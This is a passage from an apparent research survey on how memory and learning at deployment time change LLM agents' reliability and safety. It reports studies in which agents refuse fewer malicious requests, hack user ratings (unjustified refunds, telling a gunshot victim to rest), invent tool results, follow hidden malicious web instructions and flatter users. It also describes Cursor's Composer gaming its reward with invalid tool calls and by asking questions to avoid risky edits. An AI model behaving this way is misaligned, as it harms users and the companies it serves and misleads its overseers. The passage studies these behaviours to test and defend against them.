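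To test whether harmful lessons lead to more harmful lessons, Wang and colleagues traced each lesson's parents, the lessons that were in the prompt when the agent produced the trajectories behind it. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on test tasks that retrieved it than on those that didn't. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged than lessons without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

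Task difficulty could explain this association. Suppose tasks involving two objects are especially hard. A lesson about such tasks will get a flag because the agent usually fails them, and so will any later lesson about the same tasks, even if both lessons are correct. The flags are also noisy, since three retrievals are enough for a verdict. If an agent succeeds on 30% of its tasks, a harmless lesson retrieved three times will coincide with three failures 34% of the time. The researchers don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they acknowledge that the audit can't establish a cause.

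A better test would start two agents with identical memory stores, add a known wrong lesson to one store, let both agents learn for a while, then delete the lesson and check whether it returns more often in that store than in the other. Wang and colleagues tested only the first step, on 30 AppWorld tasks. Qwen solved 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with wrong skills, which is one task fewer than without skills.

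Another experiment suggests that stored lessons can cause problems even when they're correct. On WebShop, Qwen's score with lesson memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened each new lesson. But adding the approved lessons to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. Either GPT-5.5 missed many mistakes, or correct lessons can also lower the score.

In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed errors in a memory that the agent rewrites after each step of a task. The memory placed the agent in a bathroom when it was in the kitchen, and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance when the agent's observations repeatedly described it as empty. The next version of the memory corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, and the location error later returned. Choi and colleagues picked this trajectory after the fact,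 and it covers only one task, so it shows only that rewriting can preserve an error despite contrary evidence.

### Failures recorded as successes

The agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents* learned from the benchmarks' own verdicts. An agent that judges itself will store some failures as successes, and may later retrieve them as examples to follow. The share of such false successes depends on three numbers: the agent's true success rate p, the proportion of real successes that the judge accepts, s, and the proportion of failures that it accepts by mistake, f. Of all the attempts stored as successes, the false ones make up

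(1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes (s = 0.9) and 30% of failures (f = 0.3). If an agent succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks, the judge accepts 36 of the 40 successes and 18 of the 60 failures. The store then holds 54 "successes", of which 18 (33%) are actually failures. If the agent succeeds on 80 tasks instead, the judge accepts 72 successes and 6 failures, so only 8% of the stored "successes" are failures.

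| True success rate | False "successes", f = 0.3 | False "successes", f = 0.1 | False "failures", f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 31% | 3% |
| 40% | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| 60% | 18% | 7% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% | 3% | 36% |

Weaker models are therefore at a disadvantage even with an equally good judge, because they produce more failures that the judge can mislabel. When they judge themselves, f is probably higher too. False successes could also lower the success rate, which would increase their share of the next batch of records. A strong model starting on an unfamiliar kind of work faces the same problems, since p is its success rate on that work, not its overall average.

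Strong models have the opposite problem, shown in the last column. At a success rate of 80%, more than a third of the attempts stored as failures actually succeeded. A system that uses these attempts to write lessons about what to avoid would then warn the agent against methods that work.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't determine what share of the stored successes are false. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of its tasks and its judge is right 75% of the time. If all the judge's mistakes are accepted failures, 38% of the stored successes are false, but if they are all rejected successes, none are. An operator who checks a sample of verdicts should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately.

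Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, observed an extreme case with a simulated household robot. After each attempt, the agent wrote a report for its memory that included its own verdict on whether it had succeeded. A compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 made 306 attempts to swap a mug and a cube. It reported success every time, but only 75.5% of the attempts had succeeded, so its judge had s = 1 and f = 1.

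The effect on later attempts is unclear. Qwen3 Coder became slightly worse at the swap as its memory grew to three attempts, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that mislabelled memories were the cause. But they also found that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek improved slightly, and they call the overall effect of memory on success inconclusive.

### Following a memory that conflicts with the task

The damage from a wrong memory depends on whether the agent follows it. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave web agents short pieces of advice that were either helpful or plausible but wrong for the task. On 77 WebArena tasks, the agents' first action followed the wrong advice 63% to 72% of the time across the five models. On the tasks where they followed it, their success rates were between 17% and 31%. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 49.0% to 23.5%, while the small Gemma-4-E4B, whose success rate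 was already low, fell from 23.4% to 21.3%.

The researchers had chosen these tasks because memory changed the result for at least one of two Qwen models, and this selection probably exaggerates the effect. They therefore built MemTrapBench, a set of 231 browser tasks that each include a tempting wrong path. The agent saw the advice at every step.

| Model | No memory | Helpful memory | Wrong memory | Successes lost to wrong memory |
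|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 36.3% | 1.3% | 88% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 53.2% | 1.3% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | 62.3% | 6.9% | 79% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger agents suffer more damage, which is true in percentage points, but only because those agents had more successes to lose. All four models lost nearly all their successes, and the strongest kept the largest share. Among these four, a better model doesn't seem to protect an agent from a bad store.

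Agents also rarely recovered from wrong advice. On WebArena, once it had led the two Qwen models away from the path they took without memory, they returned to that path in only 7% to 15% of cases, compared with 27% to 42% when the advice was helpful. The harm grew with task length, and there was no clear effect on a benchmark whose tasks typically take three steps.

Telling Qwen3.5-27B to verify the advice before acting on it reduced the harm by 17.2 points, but also reduced the benefit of helpful advice by 11.0 points. A more selective policy is to attempt each task without memory and retry with memory only after a failure. With helpful advice, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 50.6% of the WebArena tasks under this policy, compared with 41.6% when it always had the advice. The policy depends on knowing when an attempt has failed, so it would never have led DeepSeek's robot to retry.

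People or Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all of this advice, and they meant the wrong versions to be believable. An agent's own wrong lessons may be easier to dismiss, or harder because the same model writes and reads them.

### Knowledge that has gone out of date

A lesson can also be correct when the agent writes it and become wrong later, as notes about the database in CL-Bench did after the database migration. Retrieval by similarity doesn't filter out outdated statements, because they resemble the question as closely as current ones do. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 468 facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the store kept every version of a fact, the top result was outdated for 53% of the questions.

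Sorting the two closest results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. But the old version was still among the top five results for 97% of the questions, and one of the two models Murshed tested gave worse answers with sorted results than with unsorted results. Replacing the old version solves this, but only if the system recognises that two statements concern the same fact. Exact name matching put the current version first 97.2% of the time when every statement gave the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone, the figure fell to 16.9%.

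Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of keeping an outdated fact alongside the current one in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. They gave models four statements that included the current fact, and the models answered every question correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, even though the current fact was still included.

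Larger models may be better at choosing between old and new versions of the same information, but they depend on the dates being right. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, compared four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When the memory held both the old value and the current one, the two smaller models chose the old one half the time and the two larger ones almost never did. In another test, a calendar gave the correct meeting room and a stored note gave the old one. The 8-billion-parameter model always ignored a plain note, but it followed the note in up to 100% of cases when the researchers made it look newer than the calendar entry. A memory system could create this situation if it stamps an old lesson with today's date whenever it merges or rewrites it. All four models are small, so the largest current models may behave differently.

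An agent can do worse with outdated memories than with no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that learns which tool works for each kind of task. Partway through the sequence of tasks, the correct tools changed without notice. With an append-only store, which never removes anything, the agent then succeeded on 21% of tasks, compared with 31% without memory. With the authors' own system, which withdraws contradicted memories, it succeeded on 95%. The results were almost the same when the tools processed real files.

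A store does net harm when the agent's chance of seeing an outdated item, multiplied by its chance of following it, exceeds the benefit from everything else in the store. If an agent sees an outdated item on half its tasks and follows it two-thirds of the time, the rest of the store has to add more than 33 percentage points to make up for it.

Overwriting old entries with new successes didn't help after the change, and the agent also scored 21% with that store. It kept using the old tool, so it never had a success with the new one to record. An agent that gives up on a good method too early gets stuck in the same way.

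The system that did recover counts failures as evidence. It estimates a memory's reliability as (successes + 1)/(all trials + 2) and withdraws the memory when this falls below 0.3. That rule alone would be far too slow, because a memory with 20 successes and no failures would need 49 failures in a row before the system withdrew it. Any score that averages over a memory's whole history has this weakness, and the memories that have worked longest take longest to remove. The system therefore also checks the most recent outcomes, and once it has at least three, it withdraws the memory if fewer than about a third were successes.

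These simulations used fixed rules in place of a language model, so they show how the stores behave but not how often a real model would follow an outdated item. In a separate test with a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 300 questions about changing facts. It got 58.3% right when the store kept everything and 89.0% right when the store kept only current values.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated a user whose preferences change. After those preferences completely reversed, the agent was right 13.8% of the time with the append-only store, compared with 83.7% without memory. A system that withdrew old preferences and tested new ones before using them was right 87.2% of the time after the reversal, but over the whole stream it did no better than the agent without memory.

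## When learning makes an agent less safe

An agent can get better at its work while becoming less safe. Suppose an expense assistant has learned from hundreds of claims that employees are happiest when it processes them quickly. Its success rate has gone up, but it has stopped asking about missing receipts. When someone asks it to split a large purchase into several small ones to stay under an approval limit, it does so. This is conduct drift, which happens when what an agent has learned since release changes how safely or honestly it behaves. The agent may refuse fewer harmful requests or seek people's approval instead of doing what its user or operator needs.

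A success curve can't show either change, because it only counts completed tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) measured usefulness and harm separately for 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method, all running MiniMax-M2.7, and compared each with the same agent without learning. The learning agents completed more harmless tasks in 15 combinations and more malicious ones in 17, so at least 11 combinations became both more useful and more harmful.

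In Mao and colleagues' study, half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard. When someone later asks only for the standard set-up, the agent installs the same script. An agent could learn bad habits from such requests, but agents can also become less safe when every task they learn from is harmless.

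### Harmless work and fewer refusals

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful results "misevolution". In one experiment, the coding agent SE-Agent, running Qwen3-Coder-480B, went through 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three rounds and wrote down strategies. The researchers then put these strategies in the model's prompt and gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malicious software.

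| | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bug-fixing tasks solved | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Malicious requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% |

After learning, the model neither refused nor fulfilled the remaining 25% of requests. Its responses to these probably received the grading scale's intermediate scores, which are for irrelevant or incomplete code.

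However, the two prompts differed in more than the stored strategies. The prompt used before learning only described a helpful coding assistant, while the one used after learning also encouraged the model to use its experience to complete the current task. That encouragement could make a refusal less likely regardless of what the strategies contained, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the strategies themselves.

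Shao and colleagues found a similar decline with another model and memory system. After Qwen2.5-72B built up a memory of ordinary programming tasks, it refused 11.9% of the malicious requests, down from 46.3%, and fulfilled 75.0%, up from 53.1%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The agents first stored experience from harmless tasks only, on websites or in a simulated household. They were then given harmful tasks from three benchmarks: BrowserART (100 tasks in a web browser), the web part of Agent-SafetyBench (657 tasks) and SafeAgentBench (269 household tasks). The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks on which the agent acted unsafely, before and after it received workflows from Agent Workflow Memory.

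| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
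| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these differences were small. Claude's increase on BrowserART was six tasks, and Qwen3-8B's increase on Agent-SafetyBench was about 12 tasks out of 657. But all 21 comparisons showed an increase, which would be very unlikely if memory had no effect. The average increase was 11.9 points on BrowserART, 3.4 on Agent-SafetyBench and 7.7 on SafeAgentBench.

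### How the decline develops

Zhao and colleagues also tracked agents using ReasoningBank as their memory stores grew. They tested safety after every 20 household tasks and every 10 web tasks. Unsafe behaviour increased early and stayed high, and none of the seven models returned to its initial level.

To see whether an agent would recover over a longer period, they ran Qwen3-32B on web tasks for more than 800 steps. Its unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This is weak evidence for the continuing decline in safety they describe, because the change is about 20 test cases from one run of one model. However, safety didn't recover by itself during the run.

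The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a steadier decline. If each update reduced safety compliance by 1%, compliance would fall by about 40% after 50 updates, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. This assumes that every update does the same proportional damage, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, most of the damage came early. An operator who waits until a store is large before testing its safety would so find the problem late.

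### Why harmless lessons have this effect

Zhao and colleagues attribute this loss of safety to stored experience teaching an agent how to act, but not when to refuse. One agent had a lesson about finding and activating key components, such as lights, to make progress on a task. When asked to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent cited this lesson and planned the whole task. The lesson was sound, but it encouraged the agent to carry out a request it should have questioned.

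The longer prompt could also be the cause, if extra text weakens the effect of safety training. To test this, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the ordinary instructions by the same amount. The table gives the average unsafe rate for the five models in this experiment.

| | No memory | With lessons | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
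| SafeAgentBench | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Length alone made almost no difference, but this result applies only to prompts with a few short lessons. A playbook of tens of thousands of tokens might have a different effect.

An effect of the text surrounding the lessons is harder to rule out. ReasoningBank's prompt introduces the lessons as possible help with the task and instructs the model to discuss each one before acting. The researchers removed this introduction together with the lessons, so their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

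Other results suggest that the lessons themselves matter. GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B behaved less safely when they saw more lessons, even though the introduction stayed the same and length alone had little effect. Storing lessons about refusals also limited the increase in unsafe behaviour. If the introduction caused the whole problem, changing the number or content of the lessons should have made no difference. A more direct test would keep the introduction and replace the lessons with irrelevant ones of the same length.

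Memory also made the agents more competent, which explains part of the increase. Three annotators examined cases in which an agent had behaved safely without memory and unsafely with it. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. Without them, the agent had seemed safe only because it couldn't produce a usable plan. On BrowserART, the same explanation applied to 0% to 17% of cases.

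Harm from greater competence is just as real as harm from weakened refusals, but it needs a different remedy. Restoring a model's original willingness to refuse won't help if it would have complied with the request from the start.

### Exploiting user ratings

An agent that learns from ratings may learn to get good ratings without doing good work. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking. The agent follows a simple rule that correlated with past success, even when the rule conflicts with what the user wants or the interests of others, such as the company that runs the agent.

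In one example, a customer asked a service agent about the company's exchange policy. In the agent's memory, refunds had succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining a policy had succeeded 2% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by refunding the customer's latest order, citing the 99.5% success rate. In a medical example, the same model told a user with a gunshot wound to rest and breathe deeply, because earlier users had given low ratings to advice to go to hospital.

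The researchers wrote the memories for these 40 cases by hand, with ten cases each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They tested seven models, which acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, but the models differed widely. In the one run with published counts, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 39 of the 40 cases and GPT-5 failed 14.

The cases show what a model may do with a badly biased memory, but not how often an agent would build one. The service agent's prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so the model was partly following its instructions. Shao and colleagues report no unsafe answers without memory, which suggests that this definition alone wasn't enough to cause them. But they asked the automated judge whether memory had led the agent to an inappropriate decision. If they asked the same question about the runs without memory, the answer would nearly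 always have been no.

The researchers also let a service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers. The agent, running Qwen2.5-72B, behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. According to the researchers, it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

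This suggests that a single incident can change an agent's conduct, but the evidence comes from only one run, with ten test questions at each checkpoint. An agent that behaves unsafely 20% of the time would pass all ten questions 11% of the time, so the earlier stability may be partly luck.

The simulated ratings may also have been unusually easy to exploit. The evaluator's published instructions are to give a high score only if a seller lies about a product, so any agent that learned well from such ratings would learn to behave badly. However, those instructions describe the sale of a drone, and the researchers may have used different ones for the refunds.

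### Newer models and a counterexample

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. They work at the same laboratory as several of the original researchers and used the same design, so this is an update more than an independent replication. These are the average unsafe rates across the 11 models:

| Scenario | Without memory | With biased memory |
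|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% |

Adding a biased memory took GPT-5.2 from no unsafe answers to ten out of ten in customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any scenario, with or without the memory. The problem affects most of these models, but a biased memory doesn't inevitably cause it.

The sales results are hard to compare with the earlier study's because 10 of the 11 models already behaved unsafely in 40% to 80% of cases without memory, whereas Shao and colleagues reported no such cases. The models may differ, or the judge may have applied a different standard. The effect of memory is much clearer in customer service and medicine, where the rates of unsafe behavior without memory were close to zero.

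Liu and colleagues also found a case in which learning seems to have made agents safer. They connected agents running in the OpenClaw framework to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. The agents could rewrite the files that guided their behaviour. The researchers then gave the file rewritten by one MiniMax-M2.1 agent to four models and tested them on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2 followed the hidden instructions on four pages instead of seven, and Qwen3-32B on ten instead of 16. The other two models each followed them on one fewer page.

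The agent probably improved because it had been reading Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness. The experiment used only one rewritten file and 30 test pages, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Resisting hidden instructions is also a different skill from refusing a user's harmful request. Still, the experiment suggests that whether an agent's conduct becomes more or less safe depends on what it learns from.

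There is less evidence about honesty. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks that required a tool and made sure the tool didn't work. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 22 tasks with a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, and in 19 without memory. GPT-4.1 did so in 21 tasks with memory and 18 without. Differences of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Reminders, stored refusals and filters

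The easiest remedy is to remind the agent that its memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, this raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and lowered the share of malicious requests fulfilled from 20.6% to 13.1%. The agent still solved 60% of its bug-fixing tasks, so the reminder did not visibly hurt its performance, but it reversed only about 28% of the drop in refusals.

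Reminders had a similarly limited effect on approval-seeking. They lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4% in the original 40-case test, and from 66% to 53% in Liu and colleagues' repeat. In the repeat, the rate without memory was 12.5%. With the reminder, GPT-5.2 stopped behaving unsafely in sales but still failed every customer-service case. Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B each failed two more sales cases, though a change that small may be due to chance.

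Another approach is to let the agent learn from its refusals. Many stores keep only successful attempts, which normally exclude refusals, so the agent never sees an example of declining a task. Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to a store of harmless experience. The agent's later behaviour became less safe when it had carried out the harmful tasks, and much less so when it had refused them. However, after learning from refusals, the agent also refused some harmless tasks and so completed fewer of them.

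In the household tests, storing a mixture of refusals and completed harmful tasks gave results in between. This isn't a sensible compromise for an operator, since it means keeping examples of harmful work. It might be better to store the reason for each refusal and when it applies. An expense assistant could then learn to refuse to split a purchase to avoid an approval limit, but still accept several ordinary claims from an employee's trip.

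SafeEvolve, a system by Mao and colleagues, instead checks skills directly. A model looks for unsafe passages in each new skill, and a second step may delete or narrow those passages but not add anything. When the agent retrieves skills for a task, the system ranks them by usefulness and risk. It also retires skills that repeatedly lead to harm.

Tests of SafeEvolve with OpenClaw agents used harmless tasks in a new session after learning had ended. SafeEvolve reduced the share of tasks on which the agent caused harm from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agent's usefulness stayed within 0.4 points during learning, but fell in the new session because some repairs had removed steps that later tasks needed. A variant tests each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks before accepting it. This variant reduced harm by 16.0 points and kept usefulness in the new session within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent.

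A filter like this works best when a skill contains something identifiably unsafe, such as an instruction to send files to an outside address. It would probably miss the lesson that led to the candle in the cabinet. The operator has to test what the agent does with the whole store to catch such problems.

### Products that learned from their users

These experiments used benchmarks or simulated users. Most evidence from real products comes from companies that used feedback to change a model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

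OpenAI's update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

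OpenAI's usual measurements gave little warning. The model did well on most offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and began to withdraw it three days later.

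Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has trained models on live feedback more regularly. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, its expected reward is

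0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should show it only when p is above 25%. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions in total and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. This looks like a real improvement, although a programmer can also accept code that later turns out to be wrong.

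Composer, Cursor's coding agent, found ways to exploit its reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a system that can release a newly trained version every five hours. At first, the team discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

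Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A reward of zero for doing nothing is useful in Tab, where an unwanted suggestion is a distraction, but it gives a coding agent a way to avoid difficult work. When monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, the team changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are harder to hide in a live product than in a simulation, because real users want their work done. In one live test, users kept 2.28% more of Composer's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Their argument works for exploits that annoy users, such as broken tool calls, but not for exploits that users enjoy. People liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain.

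### How changed weights differ from a growing store

The product cases show that user feedback can make a model behave worse in real use, but they don't show how often this happens to agents with an experience store. A weight update combines signals from many users and affects everyone who gets the new version, whereas a store may belong to one user or team, and a single incident can change it. OpenAI saw some cases in which memories about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it in general.

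The decline can be gradual or sudden. When Shao and colleagues had small models train their own weights on programming problems, safety fell over 200 steps, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. Their service agent's conduct changed after one refund.

Changed weights are harder to inspect and correct than a memory store, so the usual remedy is to return to an earlier version of the model. Additional safety training is another option, but it raised the rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75% in one of Shao and colleagues' self-trained models.

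### Drawing a separate safety curve

Testers measure a safety curve with the same frozen-store method they use for a success curve, but the test tasks are harmful requests. At each checkpoint, they give the agent the same set of requests in a sandbox, where its actions can't do any damage.

The tester should record whether the agent refused each request, tried and failed, or carried it out. An incompetent agent would look safe if the tester counted only completed harm, and refusal counts alone would not show that an agent now succeeds at harmful tasks it used to fail at.

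The set also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. If an expense assistant refuses every request that mentions an approval limit, its refusal rate on harmful requests will be high, but it will be useless to many employees. The rate of unnecessary refusals should appear beside the safety curve.

To detect approval-seeking, the tester needs cases in which the answer the user wants is wrong. A customer might ask about a refund that the policy doesn't allow, or an employee might want the assistant to accept a receipt for a clearly private purchase. The tester should score these cases against the policy, regardless of user satisfaction. Tests of false permission are also useful. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) mentions a benchmark, EAL-Bench, that examines whether false memories of authorization lead agents to take unauthorized actions.

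As with success rates, each checkpoint needs to be compared with a run that has an empty memory store but an otherwise identical prompt. Shao and colleagues' coding experiment lacked this comparison.

The operator needs more requests to detect a smaller change. Suppose the agent carries out 5% of harmful requests with an empty store. If each request is an independent test, about 50 requests give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, but detecting a rise to 10% takes about 440.

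Harm can appear early or after a single incident, so testers should first test the agent after its first few dozen tasks, and again whenever it receives unusually strong praise for making an exception to the rules. They should count serious harms separately, because one unauthorised payment can matter more than 20 harmless lapses in tone.

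## Keeping a learning agent reliable in service

A test describes an agent only as it was that day. In service, the agent's store keeps changing, and a lesson written today can cause failures for months. The operator therefore needs to manage stored items throughout their life, starting with rules about what the agent may write and a record of where each item came from. The operator then needs to review the store regularly, save versions of it, test each version before use, monitor the agent live, and be able to restore an earlier version when something breaks.

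### What the agent may write

An expense assistant may record that the claim form rejects HEIC files, but it shouldn't store employees' bank details or rules about who may approve what. A mistake in a stored approval rule would change what the agent treats as allowed, so those rules belong in instructions that only the operator can edit. The agent should also be careful with text from receipts and emails, since an attacker could have planted it.

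Separate stores make such limits easier to enforce. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, a product announcement, suggests a read-only store for the whole organisation and a writable one for each user, so that one employee's preference can't become a rule for everyone. A read-only store also prevents the agent from changing or deleting valid rules. In a test by Letta, a company that makes software for agents with memory, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook a legitimate standing instruction for a planted attack and deleted it.

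Rules about which lessons are worth keeping can backfire. In experiments for Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when told to record only failures. They did better with a general notice that a memory folder was available. The older Sonnet 4.6 needed more help because it often didn't open its notes. Telling it to read them first and to check its guesses raised its score from 0.364 to 0.641, according to Lorica. Instructions for writing to memory therefore need retesting whenever the model changes.

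### Where each item came from

Each item should record the task it came from, the date of the observation, the model that wrote it, the feedback it was based on and the lessons that were in the prompt at the time. With this record, an operator who finds a wrong lesson can also find everything the agent derived from it. The observation date should stay the same when a system merges or rewrites the item.

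Newer models record some of this unprompted. Anthropic ran several Claude models on CL-Bench's database questions, each in a fresh session with only a memory folder carried over. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, while Opus 5 usually wrote down a rule, how it knew the rule was right, and the pitfalls it had met. 박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, gives the average scores as 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without for Opus 5.5, and 0.833 and 0.644 for Sonnet 5.5.

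### MemGuard

Most systems use the verdict on a task only once, to decide whether to store a lesson. MemGuard (Wang et al., August 2026) keeps the verdict with the lesson and uses it again when retrieving, merging or archiving the lesson.

After each task, a model scores the trajectory from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the answer, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. The model's input includes only information available to the agent, such as error messages and public tests. Each score v is rescaled to (v − 1)/4, and the reward R is the average of the four rescaled scores. A lesson becomes active only if R is at least 0.70 and a separate measure of confidence is at least 0.60.

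In the researchers' example, an agent filters a table of users and edits the first row without checking whose it is. The website confirms the edit, but the scores are only 3, 3, 3 and 2, so

R = (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.44

which is too low for a lesson to follow. MemGuard instead keeps a provisional warning to check a row's identity after sorting or filtering.

The researchers compared MemGuard with ReasoningBank and with a filter that uses the same verdicts once and then drops them. These are the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged over five runs:

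| Benchmark | No memory | ReasoningBank | Filter only | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 68.4% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.2% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| WebArena | 56.4% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 69.1% |
| Mind2Web (correct steps) | 46.4% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 55.5% |

MemGuard did best in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, beating ReasoningBank by 2.4 to 7.9 points. The share of that gain that comes from keeping the verdict varies a lot. On WebArena, the filter alone accounts for 4.7 of the 6.0 points gained with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 1.5 of the 7.9 points gained with Qwen-3.5-Plus.

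Wang and colleagues inspected 800 verdicts and found 60 in which the model had wrongly accepted a trajectory. MemGuard's other rules kept 38 of the resulting lessons out of active use, but the other 22, more than a third, became active. Agents later retrieved 18 of these, of which 12 influenced an action and six coincided with a failed task. MemGuard therefore reduces the need for accurate feedback but doesn't remove it.

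The long-stream test is closer to service. Qwen-3.5-Plus worked through all 2,294 issues in the full SWE-bench in the order people reported them, with a store limited to 384 items. Over five equal stretches of the stream, MemGuard's lead over ReasoningBank was 0.00, 0.66, 4.04, 4.25 and 5.88 percentage points. Its overall lead was 2.96 points, or about 68 issues, and it took 41.2 steps per issue, compared with 43.3 for ReasoningBank.

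Better maintenance should produce a widening lead, but the experiment had only two runs per method and no run without memory. It therefore can't show whether MemGuard kept improving, or whether it held steady while ReasoningBank got worse.

MemGuard's checks added fairly little to total token use because the agent needed fewer steps. With Qwen-3.5-Plus, a task in the four main benchmarks used about 81,000 tokens, compared with 78,500 without memory and 84,000 with ReasoningBank.

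### Reviewing and expiring items

Some items become wrong and others are simply never used. Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, combine both in one score for an agent that operates phone apps. Each stored plan has the value

[ln(1 + n) + v] × 1/(1 + e^(β(Δt − T))) × 1/(1 + γK)

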